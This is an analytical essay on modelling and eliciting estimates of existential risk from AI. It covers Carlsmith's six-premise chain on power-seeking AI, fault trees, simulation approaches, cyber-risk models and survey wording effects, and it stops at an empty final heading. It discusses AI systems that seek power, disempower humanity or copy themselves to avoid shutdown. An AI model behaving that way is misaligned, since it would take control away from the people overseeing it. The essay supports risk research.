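A table of combinations shows which developments could occur together but not how likely they are. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, instead began with a single threat, AI systems that seek power their developers never meant them to have. He divided the route to disaster into six premises and gave each a probability. Other researchers have divided the same problem differently, and their choices affected the size of the estimate and which safeguards seem most urgent.

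### Six premises

Carlsmith wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It concerns AI systems he calls APS, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. The final premise concerns existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

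| Premise (by 2070, assuming the earlier ones are true) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
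| 5. Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5 per cent and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for routes that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent, but he gave only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises' probabilities he had changed. His original estimate was also uncertain. Low and high guesses for each premise gave totals from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood.

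The first two premises are also the most dated. A reader in late 2026 who treats both as certain gets 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 10 per cent, without changing any views on how hard AI is to control.

### What the chain shows and what it omits

Breaking a risk estimate into a chain of probabilities can show where people disagree even when their totals match. Suppose two people each put the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent. One gives APS systems a 10 per cent chance of arriving but thinks they would cause a catastrophe half the time. The other is sure they will arrive but thinks people will nearly always keep control of them. If such systems appear, the first person's estimate should rise to 50 per cent, while the second's should stay at 5 per cent.

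The chain also shows where a change of mind would affect the total most. Certainty about premise 3 or premise 5 would raise Carlsmith's total to 13 per cent, but certainty about premise 6 would barely move it. A government can't use the chain alone to decide what to do first, because halving any one of the six probabilities halves the total. The choice depends on which probability people can most easily lower, which the chain doesn't include.

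Carlsmith deliberately leaves out harm done by people using obedient AI systems, and AI failures that lead to catastrophe without any power-seeking. The chain also excludes some power-seeking routes to catastrophe, such as a laboratory building a dangerous system out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or deploying one by accident.

Other considerations are hard to see in the chain. The report discusses how an early failure might lead to product recalls, new laws or an international ban, but in the chain these responses are only part of the 35 per cent chance that premise 4 is false and the 60 per cent chance that premise 5 is false. Someone who reads only the table would not learn that public reaction to early accidents was one of Carlsmith's main reasons for hope.

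### When the steps are correlated

If six steps are independent and each has a probability of 0.8, the probability that all six happen is 0.8⁶, or about 0.26. If one underlying fact decides all six, so that they happen together or not at all, that probability is 0.8.

Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Suppose there is a two-thirds chance that AI is hard to control, in which case each of the six steps towards disaster has a probability of 0.95. Otherwise, each has a probability of 0.5. The overall probability of any one step is still 0.8 (2/3 × 0.95 + 1/3 × 0.5). But the probability of all six is 2/3 × 0.95⁶ + 1/3 × 0.5⁶, or about 0.50, which is almost twice what it would be if the steps were independent.

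Correlation can also lower the overall probability. If a trillion-dollar accident frightens governments into acting, premise 4 makes premise 5 less likely, and their joint probability may fall below 0.26.

Carlsmith's multiplication is valid in all these cases because he estimates the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true. In the example with two kinds of world, the correct probabilities are 0.80, 0.86, 0.90, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94. They rise because each completed step is further evidence that AI is hard to control, which makes the next step more likely. Using 0.80 for all six steps would give about half the correct result.

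### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, coined the phrase "multiple-stage fallacy" for the mistake of making something look improbable by dividing it into many stages. Carlsmith discusses three versions of the worry. The first is the failure to update just described. The second is that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises drives the total down. Someone who never gives a premise more than 0.9 can give a six-premise argument at most about 0.53, and a ten-premise argument at most about 0.35. The third is that the conclusion can be true even if some of the premises are false.

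Carlsmith accepts the third point and calls his estimate a lower bound for catastrophes of this kind. To address the other two, he tried a shorter argument with three premises: APS systems become feasible (65 per cent), safe ones are much harder to build than attractive but dangerous ones (35 per cent), and the dangerous ones cause an existential catastrophe (20 per cent). The product is again about 5 per cent. The steps in the longer chain that correspond to the second and third premises multiply to 32 and 25 per cent, so the two versions agree quite well. Carlsmith recognised that this is a weak test, because he was already used to thinking in six steps. A better test would give the two versions to different people.

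His more general reply is that direct estimates have problems too. Someone who gives one number for an AI takeover may overlook how many separate things it requires, much as Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters did with the Soviet invasion of Poland. In a forum discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith added that he didn't see giving up decomposition as a solution. Some outcomes do require many things to happen, and a bias in one way of estimating them doesn't show that another way is better.

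*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes a different objection, that the report asks whether humanity avoids catastrophe rather than whether it reaches a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The review compares this with a concern of the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who thought it might be more natural to see many separate ways to fail. If safety needs six independent things to go right, each with a probability of 0.8, the chance of success is 26 per cent and the risk of failure is 74 per cent. If catastrophe needs six steps with those same probabilities, the risk is only 26 per cent.

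A perfectly consistent person would get the same total from either framing, but nobody estimates that consistently. The two questions also differ in substance, because a world could avoid catastrophe by 2070, the report's deadline, and still be unsafe if its control over dangerous AI systems were fragile.

### A fault tree and a list of catastrophes

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presented a model called ASI-PATH five years before Carlsmith's report. The model is a fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes when any one is enough. If three independent causes each have a probability of 10 per cent, the resulting event has a probability of 0.1 per cent through an AND gate and 27 per cent through an OR gate.

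The disaster here is a superintelligent AI system that gains an overwhelming advantage over humanity and uses it to cause a global catastrophe. Like the later chain, the tree has six conditions near the top that must all hold:

- superintelligence through repeated self-improvement is possible;
- someone builds the first self-improving system;
- containment fails;
- people fail to give the system safe goals;
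- the system does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting dangerously.

Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities, because they thought rigorous figures would need far more research. Their model therefore has no total to compare with Carlsmith's 5 per cent, but the two models' priorities can be compared. Carlsmith's second and third premises direct attention to why companies would build and release a system they can't fully control, which makes competition, liability and testing relevant. ASI-PATH gives more prominence to confining or deterring a system that already exists. Barrett and Baum attach five kinds of intervention to the tree: review boards for risky research, safety research, technology that enhances human abilities, limits built into the AI system, and AI systems that police other AI systems. They don't model containment measures taken by the rest of society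 as interventions, although a government might think of those first.

The two models also differ on what counts as a catastrophe. Barrett and Baum assume for the sake of the analysis that losing control of the future to a superintelligence is not in itself catastrophic. Carlsmith assigns a 95 per cent probability that permanent and unintended loss of control would be catastrophic. A benevolent machine government would therefore be a safe outcome in Barrett and Baum's tree, but an unlikely exception in Carlsmith's chain.

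Some of these differences come from evidence and purpose, not from the choice between a tree and a chain. ASI-PATH drew on literature in which an AI system rapidly improves itself until it dominates the world. Carlsmith deliberately relied less on that idea and tried to answer objections that critics had since raised.

Even researchers who follow Carlsmith's argument can divide it differently. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) has separate claims for misaligned goals, power-seeking, and whether an AI system knows if it is in training or deployment. An experiment on whether models can recognise a test therefore bears directly on one claim. In Carlsmith's six-premise version, the same result would be one of many considerations behind the 40 per cent probability for premise 3.

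A third way to divide the problem is by type of catastrophe. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* takes four types from the European Union's code of practice for AI developers: weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Carlsmith's whole chain falls under loss of control. If each type had an independent probability of 5 per cent, the chance of at least one would be 19 per cent. Dividing by type therefore adds ways for a catastrophe to happen, whereas dividing a single type into steps adds conditions that must all be met.

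The types also overlap. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, an AI system beyond human control kills people with biological weapons. One analyst could classify this as loss of control and call for better training methods, while another could classify it as a weapons risk and call for stricter checks on synthetic DNA orders. If both count it, the total risk estimate will be too high, but if each leaves it to the other, nobody will work on it.

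### Out of sight, out of mind

Every division leaves something out, and analysts often add an "other" category for the rest. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment, first published in 1978, that shows how poorly this works. The researchers gave some students a fault tree of reasons a car might not start, with six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. Other students saw only three of the named branches and the "other" category. Both groups estimated how many of every 100 failures each branch would cause.

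Students who saw the full tree attributed 7.8 per cent of starting failures to "other". One shortened tree left out the starting system, the ignition and mischief. If the students who saw it had allowed for the missing branches, they would have raised "other" to 46.8 per cent. The share only doubled, so they moved about a fifth of the missing probability into "other" and gave most of the rest to the branches they could see. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start.

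Slovic and colleagues repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average. The mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, though they presumably knew that ignition systems fail. Few AI researchers can know the causes of a future catastrophe nearly as well as a mechanic knows cars, so a line marked "other AI risks" probably gives little protection against gaps in a list.

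Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, later tested three explanations for this effect: people don't think of the missing causes, they are unsure which category a cause belongs to, or they trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. They found that failure to think of the causes was a broad threat to such estimates and that unclear categories added to the problem. This is a reason to ask people to write down causes before they see anyone else's list.

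Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general account. In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a degree of support, *s*, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of *A* as opposed to *B* is

*s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)).

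Listing the ways *A* could happen usually increases its support. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" seems more likely than "death from an accident", although both phrases cover the same deaths.

Describing the possibilities in more detail can change the judged probability of catastrophe even when no fact about AI changes. Suppose "AI catastrophe" has a support of 2 and "no catastrophe" has 8, so the judged probability is 20 per cent. If someone replaces "AI catastrophe" with three types that have a support of 1 each, the probability rises to 3/11, or 27 per cent. If someone instead spells out the ways people could avoid catastrophe, and this raises the support for "no catastrophe" to 12, the probability falls to 2/14, or 14 per cent.

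The theory gives a plausible reason why lists would raise estimates of catastrophe and chains would lower them. A list of catastrophes unpacks the ways things could go wrong, while a chain of six premises draws attention to six points at which things could go right, since the catastrophe doesn't follow if any premise fails. Tversky and Koehler found the effect stronger for probabilities than for frequencies, so asking "in how many of 100 such worlds?" might reduce it. Question wording also affects estimates of AI extinction risk. But Tversky and Koehler's experiments concerned ordinary events, and it is unknown how large the effect is for people who have spent years thinking about AI.

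### Replacing single numbers with a spread

In 2022 a health economist who writes as Froolow searched online forums for models of AI catastrophe with explicit steps and probabilities. Froolow found eleven: Carlsmith's chain and ten reviews that assigned different probabilities to its steps. The community had put far more work into estimating the probabilities than into the chain's structure.

Froolow's essay *Dissolving AI Risk* kept the chain but replaced each number with a spread of answers from a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. The essay dropped the first premise because it assumed that advanced AI would arrive. It also removed the 2070 deadline and added a step to exclude catastrophes that someone orders an AI system to cause.

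Froolow's simulation picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same technique in 2018 to argue that the absence of visible alien civilisations is not very surprising. Just over half of Froolow's runs gave a risk below 3 per cent, while about one in twenty gave 50 per cent or more. The headline figure was 1.6 per cent, but the same survey gave 18.7 per cent when Froolow ignored the uncertainty.

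A smaller example shows what causes such a fall. Suppose there are two steps, and for each, half the respondents say 0.9 and half say 0.1. The average answers multiply to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Drawing one answer at random for each step and multiplying them gives 0.81 a quarter of the time, 0.09 half the time and 0.01 a quarter of the time. When the draws for different steps are independent, the average of the products always equals the product of the averages, so it is still 0.25 here, but the median is only 0.09.

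Froolow preferred a third summary, the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate it, an analyst converts each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the *n* odds, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back to a probability. In the small example this gives about 0.13. In the essay, too, the simple average stayed at roughly 15 per cent, so most of the fall came from the choice of summary.

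That choice is hard to defend for decisions about prevention. If each run is a possible world, the overall chance of catastrophe is the average across all the worlds, with the few very dangerous ones given full weight. In the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk*, one reader defended the geometric mean of odds as a good default, with exceptions, for combining forecasts from equally well-informed people. Another asked whether it meant anything as an average over worlds. The random draws are better evidence that opinions in the survey varied widely than that the risk is 1.6 per cent.

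The draws also combine different people's answers to different steps. In the small example, suppose the people who say 0.9 for one step also say 0.9 for the other. Half the respondents then believe the risk is 0.81 and half believe it is 0.01, for an average of 0.41. Mixing their answers reduced the average to 0.25. Froolow acknowledged that the technique works poorly when steps are correlated.

The survey also provides some evidence about the multiple-stage fallacy. Respondents' direct estimates of the overall risk were roughly the same as the products of the probabilities they gave for each step. If dividing the problem always lowered estimates sharply, the products should have been much smaller. But respondents answered both kinds of question in one sitting, and some may have adjusted their answers to match. Merging the steps into four also made little difference to the headline figure,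 though it made very low-risk runs less common.

The change in priorities may be more useful than the change in the estimate. A reader of Carlsmith's total might prepare for a moderate risk, but Froolow recommended spending more to find out whether the risk is very low or very high. The most informative question, according to Froolow, was whether an AI system that seeks power could go on to disempower humanity. Experts put the chance that people would fail to stop such a system at about three in four, and non-experts put it at about one in two. This disagreement accounted for nearly all the difference between the two groups' totals.

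Froolow later used the same survey to test a change in the model's structure. The original chain leaves out timing, so it can't represent researchers solving the control problem before a catastrophe happens. The new model simulated which would happen first, an AI catastrophe, a solution to the control problem or an unrelated disaster. With the step probabilities fixed at their averages, this change lowered the estimated risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe from 9.8 to 6.7 per cent.

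This method effect is unusually easy to isolate because the people and their answers stayed the same. Its size depends on the strong assumption that the solution arrives at a single moment and removes all the risk. The model also shows a benefit from delay that the chain doesn't. Respondents' median date for a solution was 2060, only a few years after their median date for catastrophe, so in this model slowing AI development a little could prevent many of the catastrophes.

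### Two designs for cyber attacks

More recent models deal with threats that people can partly measure. In December 2025 Malcolm Murray and colleagues published *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method.
2. Divide each scenario into parameters.
3. Estimate the risk without AI.
4. Choose indicators of AI ability, such as benchmark scores.
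5. Ask experts how each score would change the parameters.
6. Combine their answers through repeated random draws.

The parameters for a cyber attack are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage each success causes. For example, 100 attackers who each try 10 times a year make 1,000 attempts. If an attack has three stages with success rates of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, 20 attempts succeed. If each causes $500,000 in damage, the annual total is $10 million. If an AI system raises one of the 0.2 success rates to 0.4, the total doubles to $20 million. If it also doubles the number of attempts, the total reaches $40 million.

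In a companion paper, Steve Barrett and others applied the design to cyber attacks, using a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics and two benchmarks of hacking ability. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), Barrett's team found that AI increased the risk across the types of attack, but for different reasons. In some it gave attackers new abilities, and in others it let them attack more often or made attacks possible for less skilled people. The right response depends on the reason. A bank facing more attempts needs defences that can handle a large number of attacks, while one facing new techniques needs to find and fix weaknesses it had considered too hard to exploit.

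The experts give a range for each parameter, so the result depends on how well they judge their own uncertainty. Slovic and colleagues report that when people set bounds they are 98 per cent sure of, the true value falls outside them 20 to 50 per cent of the time. In one study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be built before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges contained it. The reviewers of the 1975 reactor study were also certain that its error bands were too narrow. Sampling thousands of random values from the experts' ranges does not correct such overconfidence, so it carries through to the final estimate.

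Krystal Jackson and others proposed the second design, a Bayesian network. This is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table giving each variable's probability for every combination of its causes. It can represent correlation directly. In the earlier six-step example, a variable for whether AI is hard to control would have an arrow to every step, and the calculation would give 0.50 without further adjustment. Jackson and colleagues point out that most current models assume independence, although an AI system that is good at writing malware will probably also be good at helping the malware avoid detection.

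A network can require many probability judgments. A yes-or-no variable with five yes-or-no causes needs 32, and one with ten needs 1,024. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it is poorly suited to modeling a contest in which attackers and defenders respond to each other.

The two designs lead their users to ask different questions. Suppose a new AI system is much better at writing malware. A team using scenarios would update attackers' chance of success at the malware-writing stage and ask whether that stage had been holding them back. If attackers already succeeded there nine times in ten, the expected damage could rise by at most a ninth, and the team might advise spending money on another stage. A team using the network would ask whether the probability of serious harm had crossed a limit set in advance. If it had, the response could be an audit or a pause in deployment. The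 network also includes defences as variables, so a company could stay below the limit by improving them.

A set of scenarios covers only some of the possible attacks, so Jackson and colleagues warn that its total risk may be a lower bound. A lower bound is good enough for choosing between two defences, but using it for a safety limit could be dangerous, because a regulator might approve a system whose true risk was well above the estimate.

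Slow social harms don't fit easily into either design. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method works for diffuse risks such as labour market disruption, which build up through cascading effects over time. A gradual loss of human influence would build up in much the same way. An organisation that tracked only dangers it could express as a series of attacks with a cost in dollars would probably leave out this loss of influence, whatever the experts thought of it.

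Murray and Jackson both helped write the 2026 paper, which compares the assumptions and strengths of their designs but doesn't run them on the same data. For anyone who tries, the paper suggests checking whether two models rank the same three safeguards in the same order, even if they disagree widely about annual damage. For a government with a limited budget, the order may matter more than the damage estimates.

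## Survey wording and estimates of human extinction from AI

The probabilities in Carlsmith's chain, and in the models that revised it, began as people's answers to questions. If a question's wording can change the answer, two risk estimates may differ even before the probabilities are multiplied together. Surveys are well suited to measuring this effect because researchers can randomly assign different versions of a question within a large group.

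### Three questions about extinction

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the October 2023 survey. The group contacted people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 of them (15 per cent) responded. Nearly all respondents answered one of three questions, assigned at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

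| Cause named in the question | Year | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 15.7% | 5% |
| Future AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 2022 | 162 | 20.5% | 10% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 2023 | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

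Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. For example, if terrorists started a pandemic with the help of an obedient AI system, it would count as a result of AI advances but not of an inability to control AI. Extinction from losing control of AI therefore can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, yet the median answer to the narrower question was twice as high in both years. Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern in professional forecasters, who thought a diplomatic break more likely when the question included a cause.

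The medians exaggerate the effect of wording. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent when a few of them change their answers. The means for 2023 differ by 3.2 percentage points, or about a fifth. That difference is still roughly 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Adding a 100-year deadline lowered the mean by less than two percentage points and did not change the median. Researchers may have expected nearly all of the danger to come within a century, or paid little attention to the deadline.

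Participants also answered a more general question, in which they assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people and divided 100 per cent among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. On average they gave 9 per cent to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. This figure should be higher than the means for the direct questions, because the category is wider and the question assumes that such machines will arrive, but it was only about half as high. Support theory may explain the difference, since the general question listed four competing outcomes, while the direct questions left people to think of the alternatives themselves.

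Grace and colleagues treat the similarity of these answers as robust evidence that most AI researchers see a nontrivial risk, which seems fair because the median was at least 5 per cent under every wording. But the share of researchers who put the risk at 10 per cent or more ranged from 38 to 51 per cent across the four questions, so a journalist could report either a minority or a slim majority, depending on which question they chose.

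### Years and probabilities

AI Impacts found a larger effect when it asked about timing. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, describes two question formats. Some respondents gave the years by which an event would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of having happened. Others gave the probability that it would happen within 10, 25 and 50 years. The formats are logically equivalent, since someone who thinks the chance will reach 50 per cent in 20 years should answer "50 per cent" when asked about 20 years. But the format affected the answers to every prediction question, as it had in the pilot studies.

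In 2023, researchers asked to name the years matching given probabilities put a 50 per cent chance of machines outperforming people at every task at about 2040. Those asked to give probabilities for set years put it at about 2057. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally. They fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, which produced the widely quoted date of 2047.

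The gap between tasks and occupations was even wider. Respondents gave machines a 50 per cent chance of being able to take over every occupation by 2116, almost 70 years after the date given for every task, even though an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. Wording may not fully explain the gap. The people asked about occupations had first considered specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

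These dates are not current forecasts, but they are useful for comparing the effect of wording with the effect of news. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the combined date for every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. The choice between two equivalent formats made a bigger difference, 17 years.

### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect among members of the public. It surveyed 912 college graduates alongside the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a forecasting contest it held in 2022. When answering in percentages, the graduates gave a median probability of 2 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and 5 per cent for extinction from any cause.

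In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw ten example probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming president of the United States. They then gave their own estimates by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median was 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI and 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause. The earlier median for AI was 600,000 times as high as the one in the follow-up.

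The institute had changed both the format and the examples at once. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally see a risk as smaller when it is given as a percentage than as a frequency such as 1 in 20, which is the opposite of the pattern in the institute's results. Reading a number is a different task from producing one, but this suggests that the examples caused much of the difference in estimates. Readers of the institute's announcement proposed testing this by giving some people the rare examples as percentages and others the odds format with common examples, such as 1 in 6 for a roll of a die.

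Neither answer is very reliable. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely may write "1 per cent" because it is the smallest whole number above zero, while a list of examples that ends with presidents and lightning encourages people to give a very large X in "1 in X". Researchers could check this by showing people both of their answers, explaining that 2 per cent is the same as 1 in 50, and asking them to choose a figure they can defend.

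The institute has since treated response formats as a research problem. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists finding and validating better ways to elicit low-probability forecasts among the institute's possible next projects. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) compares two formats for forecasting uncertain quantities. Forecasters either give a probability for each range of values or give the value that matches each probability. AI Impacts had split its timing questions in much the same way.

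### Experts and superforecasters

The tournament provides the strongest evidence that estimates depend more on who answers than on the question. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were specialists in fields such as AI, and others were superforecasters, who had a record of accurate forecasts on general subjects. The organisers rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

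By the end, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. For a lesser catastrophe caused by AI, the medians were 12 and 2.13 per cent. Both groups had answered the same questions through the same procedure and could read the same arguments, so most of the gap comes from who was in each group. The experts may also have had evidence that they never shared. Recruitment also matters, because "expert" covered general researchers on existential risk at think tanks as well as published AI scientists.

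The groups' forecasting records so far give little reason to prefer one group's estimates. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute reports that the groups performed equally well overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. It also found no correlation between participants' accuracy on those questions and their beliefs about existential risk, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Simple algorithms also did well, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Doing well on such questions is weak evidence that someone can judge the risk of an unprecedented disaster.

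Some readers thought the tournament had left too little time for the groups to understand each other, so the institute ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this project. The participants were 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each person had a call with someone from the other side, summarised that person's views and looked for "cruxes", near-term events that would change their minds.

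The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25 per cent at the start to 20 per cent at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Some of this small convergence came from evidence in the news and would probably have occurred without any discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the way governments and the public had begun to respond to AI after the release of GPT-4.

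The sceptics and the concerned group started from different views of how the world works. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group reasoned that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. Misunderstanding was not the main problem, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. They also agreed that powerful AI was likely by 2100, with the sceptics giving it a 90 per cent chance and the concerned group 88 per cent. One of the most useful questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the groups.

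These results suggest that ignorance doesn't fully explain low estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of advanced AI gave a median extinction risk of 9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for those who had thought little about them. But people may think more about the subject because they are already worried, and 80 hours of study barely changed the sceptics' estimates.

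The disagreement shrank when the question covered more kinds of harm over a longer period. The project had defined "existential catastrophe" narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million or its economy below $1 trillion for at least a million years. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years, the median was 32 per cent for the concerned group and 1 per cent for the sceptics. When they asked about a broad set of severe harms over the next thousand years, including very low human well-being, the medians were 40 and 30 per cent. The sceptics mostly expected harm to come later and in other forms. Listing several separate outcomes in the question may also account for part of the rise, as support theory predicts.

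Respondents would thus split into two camps in a survey that counts only extinction and collapse, but would nearly agree in one that counts every severe harm over a millennium. The definition also affects comparisons between surveys. A future in which people survive but permanently lose power to AI systems would count in the AI Impacts questions but not in this project. One participant lowered an estimate partly because such a takeover seemed more likely than extinction.

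### The size of the two effects

| What differed | What stayed the same | Results | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Advances" or "inability to control" | Pool of AI researchers | Means of 16.2% and 19.4% | 1.2 |
| Naming years or giving probabilities | Pool of AI researchers | 17 and 34 years | 2 |
| Experts or superforecasters | Tournament question and procedure | 3% and 0.38% | 8 |
| Concerned group or sceptics | Project question and procedure | 20% and 0.12% | 170 |
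| Percentages, or odds with examples | Sample of college graduates | 2% and 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The ratio of 170 is a poor guide to ordinary panel effects, because the organisers chose people who already disagreed strongly. The tournament's ratio of 8 is more typical, and still well above the wording effects among AI researchers. The effect in the test with odds is far larger than any of the others, but only members of the public took part.

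The most important gap in this evidence is that it doesn't show whether experts' answers would change in the same way. In the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one of the institute's employees thought that experts would move less because most had already considered the subject, and that superforecasters were more fluent in probability. A reader replied that the answers could still fall a lot. If the new format divided the superforecasters' answers by 1,000 and the experts' by 10,000, both much smaller reductions than the public's, the medians would become about 1 in 260,000 and 1 in 330,000, and the well-known gap between the two groups would almost disappear.

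How much this matters depends on how the estimate is used. A regulator who tolerates a risk of one in a million would act on an estimate of 2 per cent but ignore one of 1 in 30 million. Someone dividing a budget among extinction risks needs to know AI's share of the total, which varies much less. Among the graduates, the median for AI was 40 per cent of the median for all causes when they used percentages, and 50 per cent when they used odds. The same calculation gives 50 per cent for the tournament's experts and 38 per cent for the superforecasters. Dividing one median by another is crude, but it suggests that changing the format and panel can greatly alter the size of an estimate without much effect on AI's share of the total risk.

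Comparisons between published surveys usually mix the two effects. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey to an audience at Harvard University. The audience's median before the event was about 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the researchers in the AI Impacts survey. But the audience had chosen to attend, and the organisers had added a phrase to the question and offered ranges instead of a blank space. The surveys were also more than two years apart, and AI had progressed rapidly in that time. Nobody can tell from the two medians how much each difference contributed.

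### The expert panel in 2026

The institute now runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the total variation in forecasts came from individual experts' own uncertainty and the rest from disagreement between experts. Two small workshops drawn from such a panel could therefore produce quite different numbers, even if all the participants were equally expert.

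Experts and superforecasters now almost agree on some questions that used to divide them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers a survey from April and May, both groups gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The groups also gave nearly identical forecasts of how much AI would affect society by 2040. Superforecasters had raised theirs more than experts had since 2025.

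In the next survey, held in May and June, respondents estimated the probability that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050 (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The median was 62 per cent for experts, 70 per cent for superforecasters and 35 per cent for the public. The superforecasters were now slightly more pessimistic than the experts, though about a far smaller event than extinction. The 2023 project showed that people can agree on timelines and moderate harm but still disagree deeply about extinction.

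The same survey asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly. AI's share of all catastrophic risk rose from roughly 30 per cent to two-thirds. With the same panel and wording, the assumption about progress changed the estimated chance of catastrophe fivefold. News about how fast AI is advancing could change these experts' estimate by more than either of the wording effects that AI Impacts found.

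Wording has caused trouble for this panel too. Its first report presented one result as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. Readers objected that the experts had been asked to estimate what share of the panel would later say that the world matched the rapid scenario. If every expert were certain that this share would be 23 per cent, they would all be certain that most of the panel would disagree, so 23 per cent would not be their probability of rapid progress. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected the wording.

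### Language models as simulated experts

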